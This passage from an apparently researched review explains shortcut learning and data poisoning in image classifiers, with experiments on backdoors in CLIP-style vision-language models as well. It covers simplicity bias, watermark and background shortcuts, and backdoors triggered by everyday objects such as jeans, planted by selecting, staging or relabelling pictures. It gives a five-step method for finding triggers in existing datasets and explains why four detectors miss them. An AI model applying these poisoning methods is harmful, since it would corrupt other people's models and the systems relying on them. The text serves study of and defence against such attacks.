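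The first coding resembles Alberti and colleagues' experiment, which marked only the airplanes. The second is closer to One-Pixel Shortcut, in which each class has its own marked pixel and ordinary pictures have no mark. If the best rule alone determined what networks do, those trained on One-Pixel Shortcut could fall back on the objects, at least when the natural variation in those pixels is small. But a ResNet-18 scored 15.56%. Natural variation may explain part of the failure. Starvation is another possible explanation, since it would keep the network from ever giving the objects much weight.

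### A preference for simple features

Training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if one class has high values and the other has low values, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands. The linearly separable noise that Yu and colleagues found in unlearnable datasets needs only one piece, so it is as simple as a cue can be by this measure.

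Shah and colleagues then built a dataset of stacked pictures. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and the bottom half was a vehicle from CIFAR-10. Every 0 came with an automobile and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four convolutional networks, then randomly swapped one half at a time between test pictures. Swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles had essentially no effect, even on the networks' output scores. The networks could have learned the vehicles, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle halves.

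Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In synthetic data, one simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while several complex features could each predict all of them. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When the data lacked the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

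Even when the cue is missing from some examples, a network may not learn to rely on the animal. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on data with a shortcut that was usually right and a stable feature that was always right. The model used the shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted to the remaining examples, without learning to rely on the stable feature. Its training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so underfitting doesn't explain the result.

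They attribute this to a bias towards wide margins. A margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples, and gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to widen it. A feature with large values produces a wide margin with small weights, so training tends to favour it.

Margins cannot be the only reason a network settles on the cue. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can settle on a simple feature even when a complex feature separates the classes by a much wider gap. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed that a preference for the shortcut can persist in linear networks even under a penalty that keeps margins small.

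*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. A complex rule gives a shorter total only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule's description. Suppose that in the cat and dog set, the square rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 10,000. If the square is on 95% of the cats, the square rule leaves about 0.145 bits of uncertainty per picture, so the animal rule gives the shorter total after around 68,000 pictures. If the square is on every cat, the square rule already determines every label, so the animal rule's total stays longer however much data is added. Kasetty and colleagues report that networks trained on partly synthetic data moved from simple to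 complex features in the order their theory predicts.

### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "strength". *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, while *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Changing a dark grey pixel to white rather than light grey makes the cue more available, even if both versions predict the label equally well.

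They generated data from two hidden features, one of which matched the label 90% of the time. They could set the predictivity of the other feature and separately increase its availability by scaling it up. To test whether a network relied too much on this second feature, they compared the network with the best classifier for the data, found as in the worked example.

Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive and, with enough scaling, even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. On pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, ResNet-18 also favoured the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive.

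Linear models showed little of this bias because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. A linear model then has one best solution, and scaling a feature up only shrinks its weight. When a model can fit every example perfectly, as it can with a planted cue, many solutions are equally accurate, and scale can influence which one training reaches. The finding therefore need not conflict with the ±3 cue above or with the results of Puli and colleagues, who also used linear models.

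Lim and colleagues connect availability to speed. They split a network's output into components, where component $i$ has a value $\lambda_i$ that depends on the network and the data. In very wide networks, the error in that component shrinks over training time $t$ as

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the cue's $\lambda$ is ten times the object's, then when 1% of the cue's error is left, 63% of the object's error is left too. In their experiment on handwritten digits, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, as did 5% of the digits from 5 to 9. The components with the largest $\lambda$ focused on the patch.

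*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a 2026 theorem about which feature the network learns faster early in training. The spurious feature is ahead if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training pictures in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. A spurious feature that always agrees only has to be stronger than the core feature, while one that agrees 95% of the time has to be at least 11% stronger.

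A cue's availability depends only partly on its size. Lim and colleagues found that a patch became more available as it grew from one pixel to 7 by 7, which would make a single pixel the weakest version. But the search in One-Pixel Shortcut favours large and steady changes, so the cue shifts the average picture of the class. *Position* (2026) reports that earlier work established that networks first learn differences between class averages and only later how pixels vary together. That order would favour the pixel cue, because two classes of animals differ much more clearly in shape than in average colour at any one pixel. *Position* also warns that networks may actually prefer whatever occurs most often. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for a pixel that appears in every picture of a class.

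The training method also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. The training images were handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. SGD performed better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then dominant, and Muon performed better when the pixel was intense. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training method therefore cannot be sure how strong the cue needs to be.

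### How far the weights move

A larger network can represent more complicated features, so it might be expected to learn the objects along with the pixels. Wu and colleagues tested this on the one-pixel version of CIFAR-10 with six sizes of one convolutional design, WideResNet-28:

| Parameters (millions) | 0.37 | 1.47 | 5.85 | 23.36 | 93.35 | 145.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 21.20% | 14.74% | 21.75% | 18.01% | 15.36% | 18.04% |

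All six models failed, with no clear trend across a nearly 400-fold increase in size. This fits the starvation account, in which the outcome depends on which feature lowers the loss first. Extra capacity doesn't help if the training signal for using it has faded.

Wu and colleagues also measured how far a ResNet-18's weights had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The distance was much smaller for pictures with one altered pixel than for the originals. They attribute this to a minimum-norm tendency, in which gradient descent on a network with more parameters than it needs finds a solution close to its starting point. The rule based on objects also fits the training pictures, but it is further from the starting point, so training stops before reaching it.

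For a linear model with squared error and weights that start at zero, gradient descent provably finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For deep networks trained with cross-entropy, this is at best an approximation, because larger weights can keep lowering the loss after every picture is classified correctly. The short distance the weights moved is also weaker evidence than it seems that training favours nearby solutions. Networks reached high accuracy on the one-pixel pictures within a few epochs, so their weights had less time to move. The distance could therefore be short simply because training learns the cue fastest.

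The bad result from fine-tuning a pretrained network counts against the minimum-norm explanation. The network had been trained on clean pictures and already classified almost all the one-pixel pictures correctly, so a good solution was very close to the starting point, yet training moved away from that solution. Training from random weights may end at a solution close to where it started, but that closeness doesn't fully explain why training goes there.

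### Are the real features lost or only ignored?

Clean accuracy measures only a network's final answers. When it is low, the earlier layers could still extract useful information about the objects, but the final layer doesn't use it.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing all but the final layer of poisoned networks. In a ResNet-18, the frozen part turns each picture into 512 numbers, and the final layer computes class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. They then trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the original training set, and measured accuracy on clean test pictures. For comparison, they did the same with untrained networks, whose features are random.

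| Data used to train the frozen layers | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random features) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Error-maximising noise | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% | 72.08% | 62.19% | 55.58% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 58.73% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
| One pixel per class | 47.70% | 39.63% | 52.02% | 56.04% |
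| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |

A ResNet-18 trained normally on clean data reached 94.37% accuracy. Features from the error-maximising network closed 58% of the gap between random features and that figure, and features from the one-pixel network closed 20%. Features from class-wise error-minimising noise were slightly worse than random ones.

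To get these scores, the researchers saved each network after every epoch, retrained the final layer of each saved version, and reported the best result. With error-maximising noise, the features improved throughout training, and the final network still scored nearly 70%. With autoregressive patterns and class-wise random noise, the best versions came from the first epochs. The researchers describe the features learned from most other class-wise patterns as no better than random, so the single pixel's 47.70% probably also comes from an early version and overstates what the finished network retained.

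On autoregressive patterns and class-wise random noise, clean accuracy rose before it fell to chance, so these networks had started to learn the objects and then switched to the cue. Starvation, in which learning the cue first leaves little training signal for other features, can explain why a feature stops improving, but not why a network loses one it has already learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the decline to further training on the synthetic noise, which gradually corrupts the features. Weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks all weights, may add to it, because gradient updates do little to offset the shrinking of weights that no longer help lower the training loss.

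Experiments on the stacked digits and vehicles suggest that a network can also keep features without using them. Shah and colleagues found that swapping the vehicles left the outputs essentially unchanged. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the same task and reports that networks respond to the vehicle half when reduced to their top-ranked components, which the paper treats as the most important features. A test of the complete network's outputs can miss such features.

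### Two meanings of "replace"

A cue can replace the intended signal in at least two ways. It may affect only the decision, in which case the network still computes features that distinguish dogs from ships, but its final layer doesn't use them properly. A new final layer can then restore much of the accuracy. The cue may also replace the features themselves, leaving little information about the objects in the earlier layers that a new final layer could use.

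Which of these happens depends on what the network must compute to detect the cue. To use error-maximising noise, a network must learn to detect real features of other classes. A new final layer then only has to correct the labels, so this is replacement in the weaker sense. A coloured pixel requires only a detector for one colour at one position, and the network learns nothing about animals by finding it. The result is closer to replacement in the stronger sense, at least in a ResNet-18.

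Whether a network learns useful features from poisoned data also depends on its architecture and the dataset. The vision transformer beat its random-feature baseline on all six poisons in the table, while GoogLeNet fell below its own on three. A ResNet-18 trained on house-number images with error-maximising poison reached 87.06% accuracy with a new final layer, compared with 32.05% for random features. Class-wise random noise left useful features on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on the house numbers was only 27.35%.

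Retraining the final layer can show that information about the objects has survived, but it can't show that the information is gone. The new layer can only compute weighted sums of the last set of features, and useful information may remain in earlier layers or in a form that weighted sums can't extract. The accuracy that Zhang and colleagues recovered with small weight changes suggests that some of it remains. A clean accuracy of 10% is therefore weak protection for someone who perturbs photographs to keep them out of a model, if the scraper has a few thousand clean pictures as well.

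## Objects and settings that accompany a class

An ordinary object or an animal's usual habitat can predict the label just as well as an added pixel or pattern. Much of the evidence about such cues comes from datasets that nobody tampered with.

### Animals and their usual backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label was "mammal". These photographs illustrate the problem but do not measure its extent.

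Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which stand at one spot in the wild and take pictures when they sense heat or motion. Because each camera stays in place, its background hardly changes. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new ones.

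| What the network saw | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping removed most of the background and shrank the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the network had relied on the background. Even with cropped images, error more than doubled at new locations. The crops include some background, and locations also differ in lighting and camera type, so the experiment does not show that scenery caused the whole failure. Researchers still use this data to test how well wildlife classifiers transfer to new places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

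### Tags and watermarks

Text on a photograph is easier to study than scenery because a researcher can remove it or copy it to another picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did both with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text with the picture's source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark.

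The researchers compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Both did well on the test pictures. To find out why, the researchers divided each classifier's score for a picture among the picture's pixels. For some horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score came mostly from the corner with the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened its "horse" prediction, and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

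The tag therefore worked like a backdoor trigger that nobody had planted. It had not fully replaced the intended signal, because four-fifths of the horse images had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's decisions by the pixels that influenced them, they found that the classifier also used the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles at riding events.

The deep network relied on the horse and rider rather than the tag, so a cue that misleads one model may have no effect on another trained on the same pictures. However, the network had learned a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

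Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that deep networks rely on a watermark in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have Chinese text across the middle naming a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of pictures overall.

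Li and colleagues then put a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation picture. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so the effect did not depend on the exact words in the training pictures.

The carton shortcut explains only part of that fall. The network's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.56 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. The text also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and the network may associate the text with other classes too.

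The carton watermark was already known when Li and colleagues presented it as a discovery. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits earlier work with finding the same shortcut in another network, VGG16. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that ImageNet class outputs distinguish watermarked pictures from normal ones much better when the watermark is in Chinese than when it uses Latin letters, Hindi or numbers. This would be expected if networks had learned from Chinese watermarks in the training set.

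### The tank detector

A famous story about this kind of failure is probably untrue. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified every photograph held back from training but failed on new ones. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

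The writer Gwern collected versions of this story going back to 1992 for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, which pictures were sunny, and whether the cue was clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. None of them traces back to a report of the experiment.

Gwern traces the legend to a question at a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a speaker in Los Angeles describe a network that detected tanks. He recalled suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk was about research by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. An earlier report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the failure Fredkin suggested may not have been possible.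 The Army classified the project's final reports, so there was nothing public to contradict the rumour.

The failure itself is possible, though, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed with their brightened dogs and darkened cats.

Gwern argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake by accident. Developers often standardise brightness, vary the colours during training and start from a network that already recognises shapes. These precautions reduce the effect of brightness differences, but they would not remove an accompanying object, such as a tennis ball in a picture of a dog.

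Gwern also thinks the legend exaggerates the harm that biased datasets do. In a 2011 comparison, a car classifier trained on ImageNet dropped from 57% to 36% accuracy on PASCAL pictures, and none of the classifiers dropped to near zero on another dataset. These results are somewhat reassuring about accidental cues, which seldom appear in every picture of a class, but an attacker can plant a cue in every picture.

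### How much pretrained networks use context

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured how much networks trained on ImageNet depend on the scene around an object. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted the objects back at different sizes, some into their own scene and others into a scene from another picture. The table shows accuracy for objects in the centre.

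| Network | Original pictures | Object fills 1/4, own scene | Object fills 1/4, other scene | Object fills 1/16, own scene | Object fills 1/16, other scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.20% | 72.43% | 55.85% | 45.79% | 11.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.86% | 79.82% | 67.43% | 59.62% | 20.15% |
| Hiera | 84.48% | 74.07% | 47.26% | 49.45% | 4.61% |

Small objects are harder to recognise in any scene, so a fair comparison keeps the object the same size in both scenes. Changing the scene lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 34 points when it filled a sixteenth. The drop was even larger for Hiera, the newest of the three networks.

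In a harder version, the researchers put ten kinds of animal, mostly dogs, into scenes that strongly suggested something else, such as a volleyball match or a canoe trip. ResNet-50 recognised none of the smallest animals when they were in the corner.

The test is deliberately difficult. An object in ImageNet fills about half the picture on average, and the pasted objects were rectangles that included some of their old surroundings. The new scene may also contain something the network correctly recognises. The results therefore show what happens when a weak object appears in a strong context, and would overstate the errors on typical photographs. They are still relevant to an attacker, who can choose pictures in which the object is small.

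*MiMu* (2025) compared networks trained with different shortcuts and found that they relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks.

### When an object and a setting agree

Genuine photographs usually contain several cues. A dog with a tennis ball is often on grass, for example, so someone who selects pictures that show the ball will probably also collect pictures with grass.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study such combinations. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, and both mismatch it in only 0.25%. They report that methods for reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut often increase its reliance on another.

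Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this effect with a simple model. Suppose that each cue agrees with the label with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the others. The best linear classifier then gives each cue the weight

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It adds the weight if the cue supports the correct class and subtracts it if the cue points to the other class. Say the car's shape identifies its type 90% of the time in training, which gives the shape a weight of 2.20. The background and the object each agree 95% of the time and get a weight of 2.94. For a test picture in which the shape is correct, a positive total means the right answer:

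| Test picture | All cues in use | After the developer removes the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Usual background, wrong object | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Wrong background, wrong object | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Removing the background cue makes the classifier fail on cars with the wrong object, because the background had been cancelling out the object's effect. In this model, a developer may therefore see new errors even though the weight the classifier gives the object has not changed. The worst total still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75, and removing the object cue as well would make every total positive. Alavi found the predicted pattern of gains and losses in deep networks too, including ones trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues.

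### Three ways to plant an object

An attacker can pair an object with a class by choosing photographs that already show both, staging new ones, or relabeling photographs that contain the object.

| Method | What the attacker does | Are the labels correct? | Evidence that it works as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Keeps dog pictures with a tennis ball and discards the rest | Yes | Inferred from accidental cases |
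| Staging | Photographs people in particular sunglasses | Usually not, in the backdoor tests | Tested |
| Relabelling | Finds tables with a pencil on them and labels them "chair" | No | Tested |

Choosing photographs that already contain the object requires no editing or false labels, but it can require a large supply of pictures. If 2% of dog photographs contain a tennis ball, an attacker needs 250,000 dog photographs to find 5,000 with a ball. The attacker would also have to keep tennis balls out of the other classes.

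The carton watermark and the horse tag suggest that selecting photographs could work as an attack, but both were text, which varies less from picture to picture than a real object does. The camera-trap pictures show that networks can depend on a location, but no one selected them to cause a failure. In a closer case, which Gwern mentions, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier in 2016 that separated wolves from huskies by the snow, to see whether people would notice. They were testing explanations and did not measure how well selected photographs would work as an attack.

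Researchers who want a controlled cue usually edit it into the pictures. The images in UrbanCars are collages of cars, objects and backgrounds. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes how to sabotage training by overlaying each picture with handwritten digits that show its class number, so that every airplane in CIFAR-10 gets a 0. Such edits make it easy to control how often a cue appears, but they avoid the main difficulty with real objects, which is that their appearance varies.

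Experiments show directly that an attacker can use everyday objects staged in a scene as backdoor triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used more than 3,000 photographs of faces and found that accessories such as sunglasses and bandanas were highly effective triggers. Other groups used shop-bought T-shirts against object detectors and traffic cones against systems that find road lanes. The cones were added digitally to the training pictures, but real cones on the road could still activate the backdoor.

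### Finding triggers in existing datasets

Staging thousands of photographs takes a lot of work, so Wenger and colleagues looked for usable triggers in collections that already existed. They used ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of 1.7 million pictures whose labels list all the objects in each one. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each class of object. Connect two points if the objects appear together in enough pictures, and record the number of pictures on the connecting line.
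2. Look for central points. An object that appears with many other objects could trigger errors on many classes.
3. Among the classes connected to a possible trigger, find a large set whose members rarely appear together.
4. Take pictures of those classes without the trigger and leave their labels unchanged.
5. Take pictures of the same classes with the trigger and change their labels to the attacker's chosen class.

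The researchers tried several definitions of "central". One of the more consistent was betweenness, which for object $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes between objects $j$ and $k$ in the graph, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those routes that pass through $i$. Suppose jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles and horses, but no two of those three appear together. Every shortest route between two of them passes through jeans, so jeans score 3, counting each pair once, and the other three objects score 0.

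The third step prevents confusion between classes. A picture of a guitar and a chair would have only one label, so if the two often appeared together, the network might associate the chair, as well as the jeans, with the attacker's class. Finding the largest set of classes with no overlaps is computationally hard, so the researchers ran a fast approximate method several times. They ignored overlaps of fewer than 15 pictures.

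The researchers kept only triggers with at least five usable classes, each with at least 200 clean pictures and 50 pictures with the trigger. They also excluded people and body parts, which could easily appear in a photograph by accident.

The main test on Open Images used jeans, wheels and chairs as triggers. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on ImageNet, and they poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning pictures. The ImageNet tests used jeans, chain-link fences and doormats.

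| Training data | Open Images: clean accuracy | Open Images: trigger accuracy | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Central trigger, classes may overlap | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
| Central trigger, classes rarely overlap | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

The poisoned networks still recognised most ordinary pictures, so the object had become an additional cue without replacing the intended signal. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy small, but a drop of 7 or 11 percentage points could alert a developer who has a clean model for comparison.

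On Open Images, it clearly helped to choose classes that rarely overlap. On ImageNet, doing so raised clean accuracy by 11 points but lowered trigger accuracy by 13, so an attacker would have to decide which mattered more. Poor object labels may have contributed to this mixed result. ImageNet has only one official label per picture, so Wenger and colleagues used another network's predictions to list the other objects. In 20 pictures they checked by hand, their chosen setting had added 14 objects that were not there and missed 16 that were.

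The backdoor also worked in other networks. With jeans as the trigger on Open Images, trigger accuracy ranged from 61% for Inception to 75% for ResNet. Adding ten unpoisoned classes to the jeans dataset left trigger accuracy at 63% and clean accuracy at 69%, so the attacker does not have to poison every class.

### Four detectors that missed the objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four standard defences on six of these datasets:

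- **Neural Cleanse** searches for a small pattern that would turn pictures of any class into one particular class. It identified the attacker's chosen class in 16% of the models.
- **Activation Clustering** groups training pictures by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones. It found 9.7% of the poisoned pictures.
- **Spectral Signatures** looks for training pictures whose internal features are unusual in the direction in which the features vary most. It found 65.0% of the poisoned pictures.
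- **STRIP** blends a test picture with other pictures and becomes suspicious if the network's answer stays the same. It found 4.0% of the pictures with triggers.

Removing the pictures that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining reduced the attack's accuracy by only 4%, although the defence looks fairly successful. The reason may be that enough poisoned pictures remained for the attack to work. If 20 of every 100 training pictures are poisoned and the defence removes 13 of them, 7 remain. Even if it removes no clean pictures, about 8% of the new training set is still poisoned.

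The researchers suggest that real objects don't behave as the defences assume a trigger will. Jeans, for example, lack the small, fixed shape that Neural Cleanse looks for. Blending a picture with others may also hide a real object more than it hides a bright patch. The four defences date from 2018 and 2019, so their failure does not show that later methods would fail.

### Changing only the labels

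An attacker who cannot edit or choose the pictures can still relabel ones that already contain a trigger. Companies often collect their own images and pay outside workers to label them. A dishonest worker could plant a backdoor just by mislabelling the images that contain the trigger.

An early version of this attack used combinations of real objects. Chen and colleagues (2022) targeted systems that list everything in a picture by changing the labels of scenes with a particular combination, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, object that this attacker has to wait for a suitable scene. This limits an attacker who can only edit image files, but one who can place objects in front of the camera could create the scene.

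Rong and colleagues wanted a feature that the attacker could add to any picture by changing it slightly. They explain the idea with a story much like the tank legend, in which every picture taken on a cloudy day has the same false label, so the network may learn that clouds mean that label. Their actual feature is less recognisable. For CIFAR-10, they multiply the pixel values in a 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner by random weights and add up the results. They then give a false label to the 5% of training pictures with the highest totals.

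A ResNet-20 trained on these labels gave the attacker's label to 89.9% of test pictures that naturally had the feature and to 48.2% of other pictures that the researchers had slightly changed to add it. For a small vision transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%.

The high first figure is also a weakness, because it means the network now mislabels ordinary pictures. If 5% of ordinary pictures have the feature and the network mislabels 90% of them, it gets 4.5% of ordinary pictures wrong without any action by the attacker. Rong and colleagues also expect that complicated ways of varying the pictures during training would disrupt the feature.

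Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, try to find a feature that the network can learn from far fewer false labels. They train an image generator to make two versions of the pictures in each class. The versions must look natural and still belong to the class, but be easy to tell apart, for example by background colour. Another network then finds the real pictures that most resemble one of the versions, and the attacker relabels those. To use the backdoor later, the attacker uses the generator to convert a new picture to that version.

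On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Earlier label-only methods often lost more than eight points on average to exceed 50% success. On PASCAL VOC pictures with several labels each, the generated feature succeeded less often than Chen's object combinations, at 67.5% compared with 87.5%. But it was stealthier, with a score of 93.5% for recognising the targeted class, compared with 74.8% for the object combinations.

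A label-only attack can therefore be effective, but it is less convenient than one with a physical trigger. In Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker must pass each new picture through a generator before it reaches the model, whereas someone who has made jeans the trigger only has to wear them.

### Models that connect pictures with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, without further training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that adding the carton watermark affected CLIP too, raising its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage points and lowering its accuracy over all classes by 3.6 to 4.9 points. LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains carton pictures with watermarks.

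Text remains a useful test cue in newer research. *SwordBench* (2026) adds class names, such as "church", to ImageNet pictures and selects combinations that significantly reduce accuracy. It tests the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP, as well as DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

A network that starts from CLIP, which was pretrained on pictures and captions, can still depend on an object's setting. Fatima and colleagues tested one that was further trained on ImageNet. For objects that filled a quarter of the picture, its accuracy fell from 71.31% in their own scene to 46.43% in another. For the smallest objects, it fell from 44.78% to 7.15%.

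These results make object triggers in vision-language models plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the staged and relabelled backdoors in ordinary classifiers. Written words may work better as triggers than objects such as a chair or a pair of jeans, because reading the words in a picture can help a model learn to match pictures with text.

### Objects compared with pixels

| | Real object | Altered pixel |
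|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Easy to see but looks normal | Easy to miss but looks wrong once found |
| Consistency | Changes with angle, size, lighting and type | Same position and colour in every picture |
| Image processing | Usually survives resizing and compression, though cropping can remove it | Resizing and compression can blend it with its neighbours |
| Accidental activation | Likely if the object is common | Unlikely if the colour is unusual at that position |

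An object that varies in appearance, like the hats on the cats, is harder for a program that counts features to detect, but it is also harder for the network to learn. Wenger and colleagues' method relies on examples of an object looking fairly similar, but jeans and chairs vary a good deal. This may be one reason the triggers on Open Images worked only 68% of the time.

An object is clearly more useful than a pixel when the attacker cannot edit the image file. A camera may resize, sharpen and compress a picture before a classifier receives it, which could destroy a single altered pixel but would leave a traffic cone recognizable. The usual ways of varying pictures during training have mixed effects on larger cues. In Li and colleagues' tests, CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, reduced the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 40 points to 22. In Fatima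 and colleagues' tests, a combination of such methods improved accuracy in most conditions but reduced it for objects in the corner of an unfamiliar scene, from 46.57% to 36.40% for the largest objects.

A backdoor triggered by an ordinary object can activate by accident. Suppose 10% of the pictures a model receives contain jeans, and the backdoor works on 68% of them. The model would then mislabel nearly 7% of its pictures even if the attacker did nothing, and someone would probably investigate. A rarer object would cause fewer accidents, but an attacker who relabels existing photographs needs enough pictures of it with each target class. An attacker who stages new photographs can take as many pictures of an unusual object as necessary.

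## How many images must be altered

The number of pictures an attacker has to alter depends on the goal. Altering a handful of pictures among 50,000 can teach a network to associate a cue with a label, but making the network stop using the object the label names usually requires altering almost every picture of a class. Most experiments don't look for either minimum. For example, Wenger and colleagues poisoned 20% of their pictures with object triggers, and One-Pixel Shortcut alters whole classes.

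### Learning a cue from a few pictures

Yang and colleagues tested how few training pictures they had to mark with a pattern before a network would respond to it. They chose a target class, added the same pattern to a few of its training pictures and left the labels unchanged. They used CIFAR-10 and two collections of 60,000 small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing). Some patterns were small, and others covered the whole picture with fixed random noise.

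They measured the effect with a *spurious score*. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for a test picture $x$, and let $x'$ be the same picture with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test pictures for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ was 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 with ten classes. Suppose a network gives an image of a frog a 2% chance of being an airplane, and the pattern raises this to 15%. The image then counts towards the spurious score, even if the network still classifies it as a frog. A high spurious score is therefore weaker evidence of a working trigger than high trigger accuracy.

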